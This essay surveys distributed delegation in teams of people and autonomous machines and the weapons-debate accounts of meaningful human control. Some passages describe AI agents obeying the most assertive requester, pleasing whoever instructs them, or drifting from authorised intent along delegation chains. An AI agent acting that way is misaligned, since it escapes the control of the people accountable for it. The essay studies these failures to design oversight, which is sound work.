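# Distributed Delegation and Meaningful Human Control in Teams of People and Autonomous Machines

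## Human-autonomy teams and the two challenges

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous machines that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Armed forces have funded much of the research, so the usual examples are soldiers with ground robots, pilots with uncrewed aircraft, and naval crews with automated ship systems. It is fairly easy to tell who is in charge when one operator works with one machine, but much harder in distributed delegation, where several people hand tasks to several machines and the machines pass parts of those tasks on to each other. People may then lose meaningful human control, which means having enough control to be morally and legally responsible for the outcome.

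### Teams, automation and autonomy

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a review of the subject for military use, treats people and machines as a team only if they are interdependent. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not teammates because none has a role of its own that meshes with the soldier's. People who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. Rescuers, trained dogs and drones did work as a team in the search for survivors after an apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. To belong to the team, the drones had to do a part of the job that the others depended on, but they did not have to search the way a person would.

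Some researchers object to calling a group of people and machines a "team." The committee discusses the objection of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who prefers terms such as "supertools" because they make clear that the machine serves the person. The committee kept the word "team" but rejected any suggestion that teammates must be equal in authority or responsibility, and it noted general agreement in the field that the human should be in charge. Calling a machine a teammate therefore does not determine who is responsible for what it does.

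The "autonomy" in the name is distinct from automation. Automation performs a fixed function under conditions set by its designer or operator, whereas an autonomous machine has a goal and chooses at least some of the means of reaching it. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot who sets a heading and an altitude and can easily check that the autopilot is holding them. If an autonomous drone replaced the pilot's wingman on a dangerous mission, the pilot would have to trust it to respond well to threats that nobody had listed beforehand, and would probably balk at the idea.

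The boundary between automation and autonomy is less clear than the example suggests. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that both machines run on algorithms and that the distinction depends partly on the observer, while *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomy simply as a higher level of automation. The National Academies committee offers a more practical approach, asking from whom a machine is autonomous and to do what. Space hardware that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that action, even if it follows a simple rule, whereas even a highly intelligent person has low autonomy for an action they may take only on an order.

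The difference matters morally when the machine is a weapon. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and two colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO compare three weapons: a guided torpedo, a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, and an uncrewed vessel instructed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. The torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch, while the vessel has to interpret what its commanders meant by a threat. The mine falls between the two, and the researchers doubt that anyone can draw the line without expert judgement of the particular case.

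### Levels of automation and the loop

Engineers have long tried to put such differences on a scale. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. At level 7 the machine acts on its own but must tell the operator what it has done, and at level 10 it acts without asking anyone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the idea by splitting a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function can have its own level. A surveillance drone might aim its camera and sort vehicles from trees without help, leave a person to choose which vehicle to follow, and then fly the route by itself. Its level of automation would be high for three functions but low for choosing an action, which matters most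 to the people in the vehicle.

Writers on weapons tend to use a coarser scale with three positions. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that a person has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) includes "fire and forget" weapons in this category because a person picks the target, even if nobody steers the weapon afterwards. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can stop it. The service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that a weapon with a human out of the loop selects and engages targets after activation with no further human action.

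These labels give a person's position but not what the person can do from there, so the same label can describe a safeguard or the lack of one. An operator with a stop button and two seconds to use it is on the loop. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, counts some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" because the supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013), the latter a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, also pointed out that the US military's own term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with a human supervisor. Yet *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management* (Voshell, Tittle and Roth, 2016), a concept for future air battles, uses "on-the-loop" to mean that operators remain in positive control, which it aims to guarantee.

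Even with one person and one machine, a single level can't describe how much freedom the machine has. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) illustrates this with a business trip. An assistant told only "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more freedom than one who must book a particular kind of flight through a particular website. But the assistant's freedom also depends on whether each booking needs approval and whether the spending limit is $100 or $5,000. Breadth of task, authority to decide and command of resources can vary separately, and they can change within a single mission. In Miller's example, an aircraft sent to photograph a target might need approval for its plan to get airborne, decide for itself how to fly to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture.

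The problem grows with the size of the team. The TNO researchers worked with an imagined search-and-rescue team of three soldiers and five robots. That makes fifteen soldier-robot pairings, and rating four functions in each gives sixty separate levels. If any robot may hand tasks to any other, there are twenty more pairings, counting each direction separately, and eighty more levels. These levels would also change over time. In the air-battle concept of Voshell and colleagues, one aircraft can belong to several teams at once with a different role in each, and leadership passes to someone else when a leader's aircraft is damaged or lost. A statement such as "this team operates at level 7" would have no clear meaning. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, accordingly redefine a level as a pattern of roles and authorisations attached to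 tasks. This definition describes a team better, but in effect it gives up the single number.

### Delegation

Delegation connects the members of such a team. To delegate is to hand a task to another agent, who chooses how to do it within limits the delegator sets. People do this at work every day, and the idea also applies to machines because it lies between two simpler arrangements.

Remote control is one extreme. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that the armed drones the United States used widely after the attacks of 11 September 2001 did nothing without explicit instruction from a distant operator. These drones raised many ethical objections, but lack of human control was not one of them, because a person made the decision to release a weapon. At the other extreme, someone can switch on a machine and walk away, with no defined task, no limits and no means of calling it back.

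A delegator gives up some decisions and keeps others. In *Delegation Architectures*, which deals with military vehicles, Miller requires the supervisor to keep overall responsibility for the outcome and enough authority to match it. The supervisor may give detailed instructions or loose ones, for instance by calling up a "play", a named plan template whose details the machine fills in. The machine must, among other duties, report when it cannot do what the supervisor asked. A supervisor who keeps every decision saves no work, so delegation always involves some loss of detailed control, and the argument is about how much to accept.

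Delegation can come close to unsupervised operation. Miller allows for a setting in which the machine has full authority over a task and need not report back. The person then has control only through decisions made beforehand about the task, the resources and the limits. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept such decisions as a form of human control only if the person could predict the situation accurately enough when making them. That condition is easier to meet for a missile-defence gun on the open sea than for a robot in a town.

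The TNO researchers list three reasons for armed forces to accept this drawback. An enemy or a tunnel wall may block the radio link that remote control needs, events may move too fast for a remote operator, and there may be too many machines for the available people to steer. This last problem leads directly to teams in which no single person is in charge of everything.

### The two challenges

In 2021 Jurriaan van Diggelen and five colleagues described a design called DASH, short for Delegation to Autonomous Systems within Human-machine teams, and illustrated it with a military team of people and robots. They intended it to address two challenges, distributed delegation and meaningful human control, which they regarded as partly present already and partly still to come. Their summary defines neither term. In *IMMENS*, Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues later applied DASH to a planning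 system for Dutch naval ships. They describe it as a way to allow distributed delegation while maintaining meaningful human control, which implies that the navy wants to delegate but might lose control by doing so.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons. A 2015 open letter, signed by more than 3,000 AI experts, among others, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. The phrase's meaning is still contested, but one definition is enough to show why distributed delegation threatens this control. A NATO working group, quoted by the National Academies committee, describes it as the ability to make "timely, informed choices to influence AI-based systems". A person therefore needs knowledge of the situation, authority over the machine, and time to use both.

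Knowledge suffers first, because no one in a distributed team sees every order. Barnhoorn and colleagues give the example of an officer who tells a crewmate aloud to do a job. The order isn't recorded in the ship's planning system, so the system's plan drifts away from the one the crew has in mind. People who know the work predicted this risk during the evaluation of a demonstrator; it wasn't observed in an incident at sea.

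When machines sub-delegate, passing on all or part of a task, the people on the team miss the order. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on software agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that a small misreading of intent can spread quickly down a chain of agents, because each agent complies with any request that breaks no firm rule. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what such agents may access, adds that onward delegation makes the chain and its conditions harder to track. Both arguments are based on how these systems work, and neither paper measures how often the problems occur.

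Authority can be separated from responsibility, as in the "double-bind" Voshell and colleagues describe, where a person must answer for any failure of the team but the automation has the authority to act. Having several delegators makes this worse, since one may countermand another without knowing it. An obvious remedy is to route all delegation through one person. Roth and Schulte (2022) do roughly this in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*. Secondary users may request an uncrewed system, and a primary user manages the requests. This restores a clear line of authority but gives the primary user a queue to handle, and Roth and Schulte built a planning agent to help with it.

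The remaining challenge is time. A person who receives a decision too late, or with too little information, has control in name only. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this to a car that unexpectedly returns control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic, making the driver a scapegoat for a design fault. In a distributed team, a warning may have to pass through several machines before it reaches someone with the authority to act, and the order to stop must then reach whichever machine now has the task.

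Distributing decisions does not necessarily destroy control. Military command was distributed long before there were robots. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the process leading to an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the strike itself, and they conclude that there never was a single moral decision maker. In their view, several people can share control, some by setting limits in advance and others by intervening at the moment of action. A second person can also catch what the first one missed. However, armies took centuries to work out how to hold people responsible under such arrangements, and their subordinates were humans who could themselves be held responsible.

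Can people stay in charge of a team in which many of them delegate to many machines? This is a practical question that requires evidence, but the answer also depends on what counts as being in charge, and the parties to the weapons debate still disagree about that. For example, is a commander in charge if he or she sets the limits in the evening and the machines act within them the next morning with nobody watching?

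## How delegation works, and what changes when many people delegate to many machines

A commander who sets limits in the evening and leaves machines to act within them the next morning is relying on the machines to do the job, and on nobody giving them a different job overnight. Theories of delegation explain a lot about one person relying on one machine, but much less about the other people who may be relying on the same machine.

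### What it takes to rely on another agent

In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone define delegation in terms of plans, aiming for a definition that fits both people and software. Agent A delegates a task to agent B when A needs something B does and includes it in A's own plan. A task consists of an action and the result it should bring about, so asking for a result always means asking for at least one action, even if A doesn't know which.

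A can delegate a task to B without B knowing it. In weak delegation, A merely exploits what B would do anyway. For example, a patrol might post no lookout in a valley because it has noticed that another unit's drone circles there every morning. In mild delegation, A brings about B's behaviour without asking for it, as the patrol would if it lit a fire knowing that the drone's software would make it investigate. Strong delegation, which the theory also calls strict, rests on an agreement in which the patrol asks the drone to act as lookout and the drone accepts the task.

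*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) restates what must hold on A's side even in the weak case. A wants the task done and prefers to get it done through B. A also believes that B can do it and will do it in time (and that B intends to, if B is the kind of agent that has intentions). Up to this point A only trusts B. Delegation begins when A decides to rely on B instead of doing the task itself, and this decision creates the risk. The patrol has no lookout of its own, so if the drone stops coming, nobody watches the valley.

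Strong delegation also requires that B believes it can do the task, commits itself to A and intends to carry out the task for A, and that both parties know all this about each other. B then has a record of who depends on it, which a drone needs, for example, to warn a patrol that the drone is leaving.

In closed delegation, A specifies every action and B only executes them. In open delegation, A names a result, or an action too abstract to execute as it stands, and B has to work out how to do it. An order can also leave the timing open, as when "send a warning if necessary" leaves B to judge when a warning is necessary. Falcone and Castelfranchi think some openness is unavoidable with autonomous agents, mainly because the delegator rarely knows the local facts. For example, people at headquarters can't specify a route around rubble they haven't seen. But an agent that can plan for itself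 is more likely to do something the delegator did not expect.

Someone must then check whether B succeeded. A can do it, leave it to B, appoint a third agent or go without a check.

Control can weaken even with only two agents. If A gives B one part of a plan, B may know nothing about the other parts, and if the delegation is open, A may not know how B is doing its part. The two then collaborate on a plan "that they do not share and that nobody knows fully", although each part is known to at least one of them. Falcone and Castelfranchi see this as a source of flexibility, but also as a danger when B tries to help by doing more than A asked or by doing it differently. A usually welcomes such help, but if several agents hold parts of the plan, one agent's well-meant change can wreck what the others are doing.

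### Five ways to give a machine a task

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, which a supervisor can combine, and gives the machine a matching duty for each. The table applies them to a drone that watches a road.

| Instruction | Example | What the machine decides | The machine's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Keep the road under observation until noon" | The means | Reach the goal, or report that it cannot |
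| Full or partial plan | "Take off, fly to the hill, circle there" | Whatever the plan leaves out | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Negative constraint | "Do not fly over the village" | Everything else | Avoid the forbidden action or state, or report that it cannot |
| Positive constraint, or stipulation | "Pass over the bridge on the way" | The rest of the plan | Include the required action or state, or report that it cannot |
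| Policy | "Road traffic matters more than river traffic" | Which outcome to pursue when it cannot have them all | Get as much value as it can under the policy |

The choice between a goal and a plan matters most when the situation changes. If the enemy switches to another road, a drone with a detailed plan keeps circling the hill, while a drone with a goal may follow the enemy. Policy raises a different problem, because in Miller's account it carries no duty to report failure. A drone that leaves the road for something its policy rates more highly has followed its instructions, so it has no failure to report.

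A play combines several kinds of instruction under one name. The idea comes from team sports, where a coach calls a move that the players have practised and leaves the details to them. In Miller's prototype for uncrewed combat aircraft, the operator might call "Airfield Denial". The software's model of this play already includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and perhaps suppressing air defences. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then press "Finish Plan" to let the planner choose the aircraft and routes, or use the menus to set such details by hand. Five selections can be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. If the target is beyond their fuel range, the planner reports that it can't find a plan.

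Plays save a lot of effort because each name already has a meaning that both sides share. When trained pilots hear "Airfield Denial" at a briefing, they have a good general picture of the day's mission. The machine has only the task model its designers wrote. Miller acknowledged that delegating to a poorly trained subordinate can cause more work than it saves, and in 2005 he had no rigorous tests with human operators showing that plays improved performance. Experimenters have since tested play-based interfaces, and the Dutch DASH design also uses plays.

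The prototype had one mission leader, who could see the whole plan on one screen. Distributed delegation removes that leader.

### Counting the links

In a team of m users and n agents, there are m × n possible user-to-agent links if every user may give tasks to every agent. Orders from different users can conflict, so each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs of users may need to coordinate. If every agent may also pass tasks to every other agent, there are n(n−1) possible sub-delegations, counting each direction separately.

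| Possible links | 2 users, 3 agents | 4 users, 12 agents |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent, m × n | 6 | 48 |
| Pairs of users, m(m−1)/2 | 1 | 6 |
| Agent to agent, n(n−1) | 6 | 132 |
| Total | 13 | 186 |

A working team would use only a few of these possible links at any moment. A medic, for example, may never have a reason to task a minesweeper. The designers still have to decide whether to allow each link, and the people on the team have to take into account any link the designers allow.

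Most of the growth in possible delegations comes from adding machines. With four users, going from 12 machines to 24 doubles the user-to-machine links from 48 to 96 but raises the possible sub-delegations between machines from 132 to 552. The number of possible chains grows even faster. In the small team of two users and three machines, an order can pass from a user through three different machines in 2 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 12 ways. In the larger team of four users and 12 machines, there are 4 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 5,280 ways. A person who wants to know how a task ended up with a particular drone needs a record, because they can't work it out by elimination.

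### The drone, the ground robot and the unwatched road

An invented example with only two users and two machines shows how this can go wrong.

At 09:00 a commander orders a scout drone to watch a road until noon and report any vehicle. The drone accepts the task. The commander no longer needs a human lookout on the road and sends the lookout elsewhere.

At 09:20 a medic orders a ground robot to evacuate a casualty. The medic sets the goal and lets the robot choose the route, which is sensible because the medic is busy with the casualty.

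At 09:25 the robot's planner has two possible routes and cannot tell whether rubble blocks the shorter one. The robot sends a request to the nearest machine with a camera, the scout drone. The designers have allowed machines in the unit to request help from each other, and the drone's software puts the most recent valid request first, so the drone flies off to check the route.

At 09:31 a truck comes down the road and nobody sees it. The commander's screen still shows the drone on its original task, and the medic doesn't know a drone is involved.

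Every order in this story was legitimate. The commander was entitled to use the drone, the medic to use the robot, and the robot to ask for help. The designers' rule about recent requests contributed to the problem, but the opposite rule would have left the robot to guess at its route with a wounded person on board. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2026) distinguishes between being able to perform a function, being permitted to perform it, and being accountable for its outcome, which people often confuse. The drone was able and permitted to check the route, but the commander, who was accountable for the road, had no part in the decision to leave it.

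Two users and two agents have seven possible links: four from user to agent, one between the users, and two between the agents. The team used three. A brief exchange between the commander and the medic would have prevented the failure, but nothing in the system prompted either of them to speak.

### How distributed delegation fails

Small changes to the story produce different failures, and each needs a different remedy.

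Orders can conflict outright. If the medic had told the drone directly to hover over the casualty, the drone would have had two incompatible orders from two people entitled to give them. An agent needs an explicit rule for choosing between such orders. Without one, a language model may favour whoever words the request most assertively, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

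In the story, the orders to watch a road and to evacuate a casualty were compatible, but both came to require the same drone. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), a paper from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, points out that a team member can be a resource, like a printer, and that a person who could help either of two colleagues carry something usually can't help both at once. Contested resources are harder to foresee than conflicting orders. Here, the medic's order did not mention a drone, and the need for one appeared only when the robot made its plan.

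Constraints can be lost along a chain of delegation. Suppose the medic had told the robot to keep well away from a school, and the robot asked the drone only for "images of the shorter route", which passes the school. The drone would fly low over the playground without breaking any instruction it had received. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, uses the term "agency loss" for behaviour that departs from what an agent was authorised or expected to do, and notes that deeper delegation creates more opportunities for such departures. Omitting a single instruction can cause one, even if the agents have no interests of their own.

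It may be unclear who can revoke a task. When the commander finds out about the road, can the commander recall a drone that is now working on a task from the medic's robot? If a helicopter picks up the casualty and the medic cancels the evacuation, the cancellation may not reach the drone, which would then keep photographing a route nobody needs. The medic can't cancel the drone's task directly because the medic doesn't know about it.

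Finally, the team may have no shared picture of the work. *Interdependence design principles in practice* lists what teammates need to know about each other's work, including who has which task, what has started and what has finished. The commander's screen was wrong about who had which task. This was worse than showing nothing, since a commander who knew that the drone's position was uncertain might have kept the lookout.

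### Four repairs and what they cost

A priority rule would determine which task the drone puts first. If the commander's orders outrank the medic's, the drone keeps watching the road and the robot chooses its route without the drone's help. If casualties outrank surveillance, the drone leaves the road as before, but now because the rule requires it. Somebody has to decide in advance whose need comes first. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail, treats this as a normative choice and not a purely technical one. The rule must also specify whether the robot's request carries the medic's rank or the robot's own.

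Priorities can be more precise than a simple ranking. Miller describes a policy system for allocating battlefield communications, in which commanders give each kind of request a value and their superiors can modify it. In his example, a commander values a request at 0.9. The next commander up values it at 0.5 and chooses to override, so the value becomes 0.5. The commander above that values it at 0.7 and chooses to average, so it becomes 0.6. A similar system for the drone would let a senior officer raise the value of the road on a morning when an attack was likely. But the officers would set their values in advance, and the drone would act on them even if the situation had since changed.

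Exclusive ownership is simpler. Only the commander can task the drone, so it keeps watching the road. But the robot then has no scout, even if the drone could have left the road for five minutes without harm. Roth and Schulte's main reason for sharing drones is that it makes unused capacity available to people who would otherwise have no drone. A unit that insists on exclusive ownership has to buy more drones or leave some people without one.

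The owner can make the arrangement less rigid by lending the machine. *Overlaying Governance* lists limits that a delegator can place on an agent's authority, such as a restricted scope, an expiry time, a maximum length for the delegation chain, or approval by several people. The commander might lend the drone for five minutes, for route checks only, with no further lending. The expiry time helps with revocation because the loan ends even if a recall message never arrives, but the loan can also end when the drone has checked only half the route.

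With notification, the drone tells the commander before it leaves, so the commander can object or send the lookout back. This corrects the false picture with little effort in a team of two, but the number of messages grows with the team. If each of twelve agents passes on one task every ten minutes and all four users are told, every user receives twelve messages in ten minutes, most of them irrelevant. Sending each message only to the people affected requires a record of who they are. Strong delegation can provide one, but the machine would still miss a driver who has heard that the road is under observation and planned a trip accordingly, because the driver's delegation was weak and left no record.

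Sending the commander a message also doesn't settle whether the drone should leave. The road still goes unwatched if the drone leaves while the commander is reading, and waiting for an answer delays help for the casualty.

An arbiter, human or automated, would see both requests and settle them together, which is the best fix for the example as described. The arbiter could lend the drone for six minutes while the lookout returned to the road, or find another machine for the route check. But the arbiter would face the same queue of requests as the primary user in Roth and Schulte's scheme, and would be a single point of failure.

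Roth and Schulte's experiment gives an idea of how demanding the job is. Ten military helicopter pilots, each with three simulated drones, flew six short missions and fitted other users' requests for drones into their own plans. With a planning agent that proposed one solution, the pilots answered about a third faster than without help and rated their workload slightly lower, at 1.8 against 2.05 on a scale from 0 to 6. But when the researchers froze the simulation and asked where the drones were, the pilots' errors were about a quarter larger. These trends come from a small sample, and the researchers report that they were not statistically significant. If the pattern holds, help with arbitration can leave the arbiter less aware of the machines. A list of unranked alternatives avoided the larger position errors but raised the workload rating to 2.3.

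An arbiter also needs authority over everyone involved. Within one army unit, a superior officer usually has it, but if the medic works for an aid organisation or another country's forces, there may be nobody who does. *MPAC* (2026) starts from this problem and proposes a protocol for agents that serve independent parties, where no person or agent has the authority to decide for everyone.

For two users and two machines, ownership with short loans and a message to the commander would probably be enough. Four users with twelve machines would also need some arbitration and would have to accept that some requests will be delayed.

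### The case for distributing anyway

One operator who approved every task would have kept the drone on the road. But that operator would also have to track rubble, casualties and trucks at once, and the whole team would stop if the operator were hit or lost radio contact. Voshell and colleagues make this argument about air battles, where current methods depend on tight coordination over reliable networks that a capable enemy will attack. If the commander's radio fails in the example, a medic who can task machines directly can still evacuate the casualty.

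Distributed delegation has advantages even when the radios work. IJtsma and Hargis mention speed from working in parallel, complementary skills, and the chance for one member to catch another's error. A medic who knows the ground may notice that the robot has chosen a bad route that the commander would have approved without checking. IJtsma and Hargis also cite field studies in which more autonomy created new supervision and coordination work instead of reducing the workload, so an overloaded operator will not necessarily get relief.

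The more ambitious argument is that people solved this problem long ago. Miller notes that delegation to intelligent subordinates has worked repeatedly in history, particularly in war. Hierarchies make such delegation manageable partly by reducing the number of links. If four users and twelve agents form a strict hierarchy, in which everyone except the person at the top has exactly one superior, there are 15 lines of command instead of 186 possible links. Organisations also limit how many subordinates each manager has, known as the "span of control". Tomašev and colleagues want designers to work out equivalent limits for AI agents, and they warn that no single number will suit every task.

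Designers can copy the lines of command, but much of what makes human hierarchies work isn't on the organisation chart. If a human scout were in the drone's place and the robot's driver asked for help looking at some rubble, the scout might reply, "I'm watching this road for the captain. Ask him first." The scout doesn't need a rule about priorities to say this, because the scout understands why the captain wants the road watched, guesses that the driver doesn't know about it, and sees that the driver and the captain should talk. IJtsma and Hargis describe autonomous systems as brittle and literal-minded by comparison, which makes coordinating with them more rigid and tiring than coordinating within an all-human team.

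People do not always speak up either. Tomašev and colleagues draw on research in aviation and medicine, where a steep "authority gradient" between senior and junior staff can keep juniors from voicing doubts. They expect a similar reluctance in AI agents, which tend to follow instructions and please whoever gives them. They want designers to build in some friction, so that an agent questions a request that breaks no rule but looks doubtful in context. Agents built on language models can at least put such a question into words, which a drone that accepts any valid request cannot do.

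Hierarchies also pass duties down with the work. Castelfranchi (2009) observes in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* that delegation inside an organisation transfers power, resources and, more importantly, some of the delegator's responsibility. A commander can give a drone the task, the fuel and the permission, but the drone cannot take on the duty. If the truck on the road had carried attackers, an inquiry could have asked a human scout why the post was empty and punished the scout for a bad answer, but it could only have recovered a log from the drone showing a valid request at 09:25.

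## What meaningful human control requires

A machine can't take on the duty that comes with a task, so the duty has to stay with people. This is fair only if they have enough control, and campaigners, defence analysts and philosophers disagree about how much is enough.

An operator sits at a console while software searches drone footage of a town for military vehicles. When the software finds a match, the screen shows a cropped image, a label such as "rocket launcher" and a confidence score. No weapon fires unless the operator approves the strike. The operator has five seconds to approve or reject each strike, and approves nearly all of them.

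### Conditions proposed in the weapons debate

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", sets three requirements for it. The operator, and others who plan the attack, must have adequate information about the target area, why an object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its consequences.

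These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may cover several objects, but a weapon is no longer under control if it goes on to further attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, but Article 36 considers that alone "clearly not sufficient". On this view, a commander who only sets limits in the evening does not control what the machines attack the next morning.

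In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) argue that, in a case much like the console, a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without any clear awareness of the situation, does not exercise substantive control. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Orders from higher up can't make up for missing human control at the tactical level. The law of war addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack, and Roff and Moyes infer that a person must apply legal judgement to each attack at that level. But they allow another system or process to intervene to stop an attack when events move too fast for people.

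Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, based their account on weapons that armed forces already use. On the legal website Just Security, they argued that a definition misses what is new about autonomy if it rules out large numbers of weapons that have caused no controversy for decades. Their own definition is less strict and has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, proper design, testing and training make their control effective, so much of the work of ensuring control happens before an operator uses the weapon.

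*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes three kinds of limits for keeping weapons under human control. Some apply to the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack and how long and how widely it may search. Others apply to the environment, such as an exclusion zone that keeps civilians out. The rest concern supervision, including whether people can watch the weapon and stop it. The right combination depends on the circumstances.

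Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, derive the requirements of meaningful human control from the ethical and legal arguments against autonomous weapons. They give the person three jobs: catching the machine's failures, answering for the attack, and ensuring that a moral agent decides whether to use force. The control these jobs require varies with the weapon and its use, so they grade it on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level 1 a person selects the target, and at level 2 a person chooses among targets that software suggests. At level 3 a person approves a target the software has selected, and at level 4 a person watches and can abort. At level 5 nobody intervenes after activation. They make the first two levels the default, but states could agree on exceptions, such as level 4 for defending a ship against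 incoming missiles.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the basis for most later philosophical work. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary responsibility, on which people have the control that responsibility requires only if they can recognise reasons and act on them. Someone whose severe fear of open spaces makes them unable to go outside and help a person in trouble in the street lacks this control, even if they accept that there is a strong reason to help.

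A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This depends on what would happen in other circumstances, such as whether the strike would still go ahead if children were standing beside the vehicle. Good results alone don't prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies, but only by detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

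The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Their responsibility may rest on a choice made well before the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is still responsible for having drunk before driving.

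A system can meet both conditions and still do something terrible. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control, which is why the commander is guilty.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work on:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", a description of the situations in which it can operate and those in which it ought to.
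- People and machines have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge.
- Nobody has more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority.
- Links run in both directions between human decisions and machine actions. People know they are responsible when they decide, and an investigator can work back from any outcome to the decisions behind it.

The first property is hard to achieve in a place like the town. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) object that designers can't list the right conditions for an environment full of unknowns. The third property applies most directly to the console. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but lacks the ability to use that authority, and merely signs off the software's recommendations.

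### Where the verdicts differ

None of these writers discusses the operator in the town, but their conditions imply the following verdicts.

| Account | Is five-second approval enough? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No | The operator takes a positive action but lacks the required information |
| Roff and Moyes | No | The operator presses the button without real awareness |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Perhaps | A well-briefed operator might make an informed decision, but a reflex does not count |
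| SIPRI and ICRC | Only with tight limits elsewhere | A town full of civilians makes such limits hard to set |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not by default | Approving the software's selection is level 3 |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The approval does not settle it | Would the strikes change if the reasons did, and does anyone understand the system? |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | No | The operator's authority exceeds the operator's ability |

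Several verdicts become less severe if the operator is on a warship in the open sea and the software proposes to shoot down incoming missiles, since the targets are objects and the surroundings are easier to predict than a town. Even Article 36 notes that people defend such weapons as lawful because the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it works. The main disagreement is therefore about whether, and in what surroundings, decisions made beforehand can replace thought at the moment of attack.

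### A person in the loop

The console shows why having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone can influence one part of a process but not another that matters more morally. The operator can veto a strike but can't change the list of vehicles, the images that trained the software or the five-second limit. The operator may also lack the information or state of mind to use the veto well. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that such a person can be "ornamental", giving an appearance of control without affecting the decision.

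The need for a person in the loop is more controversial. The roboethicist Peter Asaro and others insist on a human decision close in time to each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have control from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists six matters a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, from its accuracy to the enemy's chances of tampering with its software. A general with an official duty to consider all this may still lack the time or knowledge to do it.

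A decision made well before an attack can be better than one made during it. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen cites the engineer Mary Cummings, who compares an operator under severe time pressure with the people who program a cruise missile to hit a fixed building. The programmers have more time to check and are less likely to make a mistake. For targets that move or appear unexpectedly, Cummings would replace human control with certification, which requires rigorous testing to prove that the weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances. This standard could allow a weapon to attack with no one watching, which Roff and Moyes would reject unless a person had applied legal judgement to that attack.

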